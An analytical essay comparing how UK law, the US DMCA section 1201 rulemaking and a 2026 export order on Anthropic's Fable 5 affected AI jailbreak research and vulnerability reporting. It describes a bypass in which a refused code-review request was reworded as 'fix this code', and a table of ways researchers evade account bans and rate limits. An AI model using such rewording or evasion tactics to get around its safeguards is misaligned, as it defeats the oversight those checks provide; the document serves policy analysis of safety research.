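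The act permits testing but doesn't require it, so a developer that would rather not know what its model can do may leave it untested. Baroness Kidron and three other peers proposed a duty on online services, including chatbots, to assess the risk that people would use them to create abuse images. Services already regulated under the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom, the communications regulator, within two working days. The amendment appears in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers, but the section that creates the image-generator offence contains no such duty.

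The British government accepted that its rule stopped useful tests and didn't stop offenders. The government's solution is closer to the verified access that AI companies offer security workers than to a safe harbor. An independent researcher who accidentally finds a flaw in a popular image tool still has no protection without authorization, and may be reluctant to tell anyone about it.

### The American copyright exemption

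Researchers in the United States asked for relief from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss requested an exemption for people who bypass access controls on generative AI models to study the models' biases.

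HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (a lobbying group for security research) and OpenPolicy supported him and asked the Office to include other harmful outputs. A group of academics, including several who co-wrote the safe harbor paper, also backed the request. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of this kind of research.

The opponents, none of them AI developers, were an association of app developers, the two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition called the Joint Creators. They argued that the wording was far too broad, and a lawyer for the Joint Creators said it covered "any computer under the sun". The disc licensors worried about televisions and players with built-in AI. Opponents also said that the researchers had not identified a digital lock that blocked them, and that the real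 obstacle was the companies' terms.

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, agreed with this last objection. She thought the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) she concluded that "contractual terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms" restricted it. The harm therefore came from the companies' rules and account bans rather than from section 1201, and she could not exempt researchers from a company's terms. The Librarian adopted her advice in full, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) announced on October 25. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, gave reporters the same explanation, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

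Perlmutter considered each barrier that the researchers had described:

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why the Register thought section 1201 did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | Open a new account after a ban, with another card and phone number | Someone who logs in with valid details has not broken a lock |
| Limit on the rate of requests | Wait longer between requests, or change internet address | Waiting complies with the limit, and the limit is not a lock on a copyrighted work |
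| Safeguards against harmful output | Write a jailbreak prompt | The system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt |

Her reasoning about jailbreaks is the most useful part for researchers. A lock keeps people out unless they have something like a password, but a model's safeguards let through an almost endless variety of prompts. A jailbreak prompt defeats the purpose of the safeguards without disabling them. She wrote that if a researcher suffers for using one, the cause is how the company interprets its terms.

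This is reassuring, but a court could still decide otherwise. Two months later Microsoft sued Storm-2139, arguing partly that people who evade a model's content filters violate the same section. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that comments on these requests, also disagreed with the Register on one point, believing that a researcher who uses a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions does break a lock. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that the agency would have supported an exemption like the one for ordinary security research.

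The two offices also weighed the evidence of deterrence differently. Supporters argued in the HPC and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) that the many signatures on the safe harbor letter showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The agency believed academics who said they feared section 1201 itself, apart from any account ban. Perlmutter replied that nobody had named a single project that the section had stopped. That was a strict test, because people rarely keep records of research they never began, but she had a point about the signatures. Signing a letter takes almost no effort, and a worried researcher may sign without having given up a project.

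Her review did find two concrete cases of what account bans do to research. The jailbreak study *MasterKey* tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no incidents. It left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts got the researchers' accounts suspended, and ran only a small test on it.

The other case is the artist Reid Southen. After Midjourney banned him, he opened two more accounts, which it also banned, but he completed his project under his own name. Perlmutter noted that the article about the project did not mention him spending substantial time or money to do so. Critics expect abusers to replace banned accounts, and Southen did the same, so at least some researchers will too when they care enough about the result. However, he was an artist investigating copies of artists' work, and a graduate student who needs the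 same account for a thesis may be less willing to risk a ban.

The supporters' proposed wording also would not have helped the researchers who had complained. It covered devices the researcher had lawfully acquired and systems whose owner had given permission. But a researcher with permission needs no exemption, and these researchers were testing online services without it. Perlmutter rewrote the request to cover them and still refused it. She added that she would hesitate to authorize research on other people's servers because heavy use of generative AI costs the company money, which might lead companies to cut free or cheap access. An exemption could also do harm by implying that everyone it left out was breaking the law.

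In the earlier example, the exemption would have made little difference. The researcher needed a benefit of $1,300 to go ahead, and only $200 of that was for the risk of a lawsuit. If section 1201 accounted for a quarter of that risk, an exemption would have reduced the required benefit to $1,250. Even if it accounted for all of the risk, the researcher would still have needed $1,100.

Perlmutter suggested Congress might act, and invited researchers to try again in the next round, due in 2027, if they can show that section 1201 itself is hindering them. The *MasterKey* case would not help them, because Baidu suspended those accounts without relying on section 1201.

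### The order against Fable 5

The third rule restricted two models, not jailbreak attempts, so the argument about bans applies to it only by analogy. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the more powerful model underneath it, which few customers could use. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that under US law, giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Anthropic would have needed licences for its foreign customers and its noncitizen employees. It turned off both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

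The cause was a report by Amazon researchers on a way past Fable's safeguards. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that the report later reached the Trump administration and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with the White House by phone. It was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic.

Anthropic had privately asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who set up the first bug bounty programs at Microsoft and the Pentagon, to read the report. She described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. When they asked Fable to "review the code for security issues", it refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and turned the results into scripts that test the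 repairs, which took several manual steps.

Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, because people who defend software find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. By the definition used so far, it was still a jailbreak attempt if the researchers made the second request to get what Fable had refused to provide in response to the first. Anyone can locate a flaw by comparing the repaired program with the original to see which lines changed. Anthropic could hardly block such requests without making Fable useless for repairs, and Moussouris concluded that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that coding models exist to fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important ones to fix. But his view relies on her description, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

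The government's side is harder to judge. It cited national security, and Anthropic said officials had pointed to a possible "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". According to dsebastien's personal blog post *The US Government Banned Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the order named no specific rule and the government never published its text. The public therefore knows the technical reason mainly from Anthropic, the company the order restricted. A defender of the order could argue that officials had good reason to worry about Mythos, the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which the UK AI Security Institute tests hacking. The defender could add that if three ordinary words got past one safeguard, others might fail too. But Kahn reports that the Amazon method did not unlock Mythos's most potent ability, which is to find several flaws and combine them into an attack without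 help.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order. About 100 security professionals had signed it by June 15, and Techzine's *Fix this code* reported more than 100. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". They said OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7 could review code similarly, so the order took a tool from defenders while attackers kept equivalent ones.

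This displacement argument is persuasive in this case. An attacker who lost Fable on Friday evening could use Opus the same night, and Moussouris says that other US models had fewer safeguards than Fable. The letter is limited, though, because most of its signers can't have read the Amazon report and their comparison covered only Fable's answers to one kind of request. Somebody who had found a way to unlock everything Mythos could do would have lost much more by switching to Kimi, because open models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months.

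The shutdown was temporary. Fable was back on general sale by September, and defenders who passed Anthropic's checks could use Mythos by October. Foreign nationals can use a model on general sale, so the government must have lifted the controls or licensed those customers by September.

### Whether finders now have a reason to keep quiet

An account ban discourages people from attempting a jailbreak, but the Fable order could discourage them from reporting one, because a report had led the government to take the model away from all its users, including people who would have used it to fix flaws.

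Let *w* be the chance that a report leads to a shutdown and *D* the finder's loss if it does. The finder gains from reporting only if the benefit exceeds *wD*. Suppose *w* is one in 500. An independent researcher who would lose $5,000 of work has an expected loss of only $10. A security firm with $2 million of contracts that depend on the model has an expected loss of $4,000, more than many bug rewards. An abuser who keeps the jailbreak secret loses nothing. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the order most discourages reporting by firms that rely on the model, and those firms are well placed to find its flaws.

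AI companies and outside experts may also become more cautious. Anthropic had asked Moussouris, an outside expert, for a second opinion. According to Kahn, a source told Axios that this choice may have inflamed tensions with the White House, where officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". After reading this, an AI company could decide not to show the next report to anyone outside, and an expert could decide that reviewing it is not worth the trouble.

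But neither Kahn nor Moussouris names anyone who has kept quiet because of the order, and the effect is probably small. Few researchers can get their findings to the White House, so the chance of a shutdown after an ordinary report is probably far below one in 500. Anthropic also still accepts reports of hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5. Its proposed severity scale might help if others adopted it, since officials could then distinguish a jailbreak that only gets code repaired from one that bypasses all the model's safeguards. The obvious way to measure the effect would be to compare the number of reports Anthropic received in the months before and after June 2026, but Anthropic does not seem to have published those figures.

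### Why the outcomes differed

| Rule | Did it cause the harm? | Relief requested | Who would benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK abuse-image offences | Yes, testers risked prosecution | A defence for one kind of test | Testers whom ministers approve | Parliament agreed, but the defence needs regulations |
| US section 1201 | Mostly not, terms and account bans did | An exemption for AI "trustworthiness" research | Any good-faith researcher | Refused |
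| Fable 5 order | Yes, it removed the models | An end to the order | Every user | Models restored |

The British exemption succeeded. It was narrow, and the government could name its users. A minister can approve a charity, attach conditions and withdraw the approval if the charity breaks them. The American request covered anyone with good intentions, and nobody can check intentions in advance. Moussouris's experience with an earlier export rule fits this pattern. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, restricted "intrusion software" in terms so broad that they covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. Moussouris and other US experts spent years renegotiating the rule and eventually won exemptions for defensive work.

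Perlmutter narrowed the American request and still refused it, so its breadth alone does not explain the refusal. Her stated reason was that section 1201 had not caused the harm. The British testers, by contrast, could show that the law itself was the obstacle and that no company could remove it for them.

The Fable case doesn't fit the pattern, since the letter's signers wanted relief for everyone. But they weren't asking for an exemption, and the harm from the order was obvious to every customer on the first day. A jailbreak ban does harm by preventing research, so researchers who object to one don't have angry customers supporting them. The British example suggests that they would do better to ask a company to approve named testers for a defined kind of test than to ask it to drop the ban.
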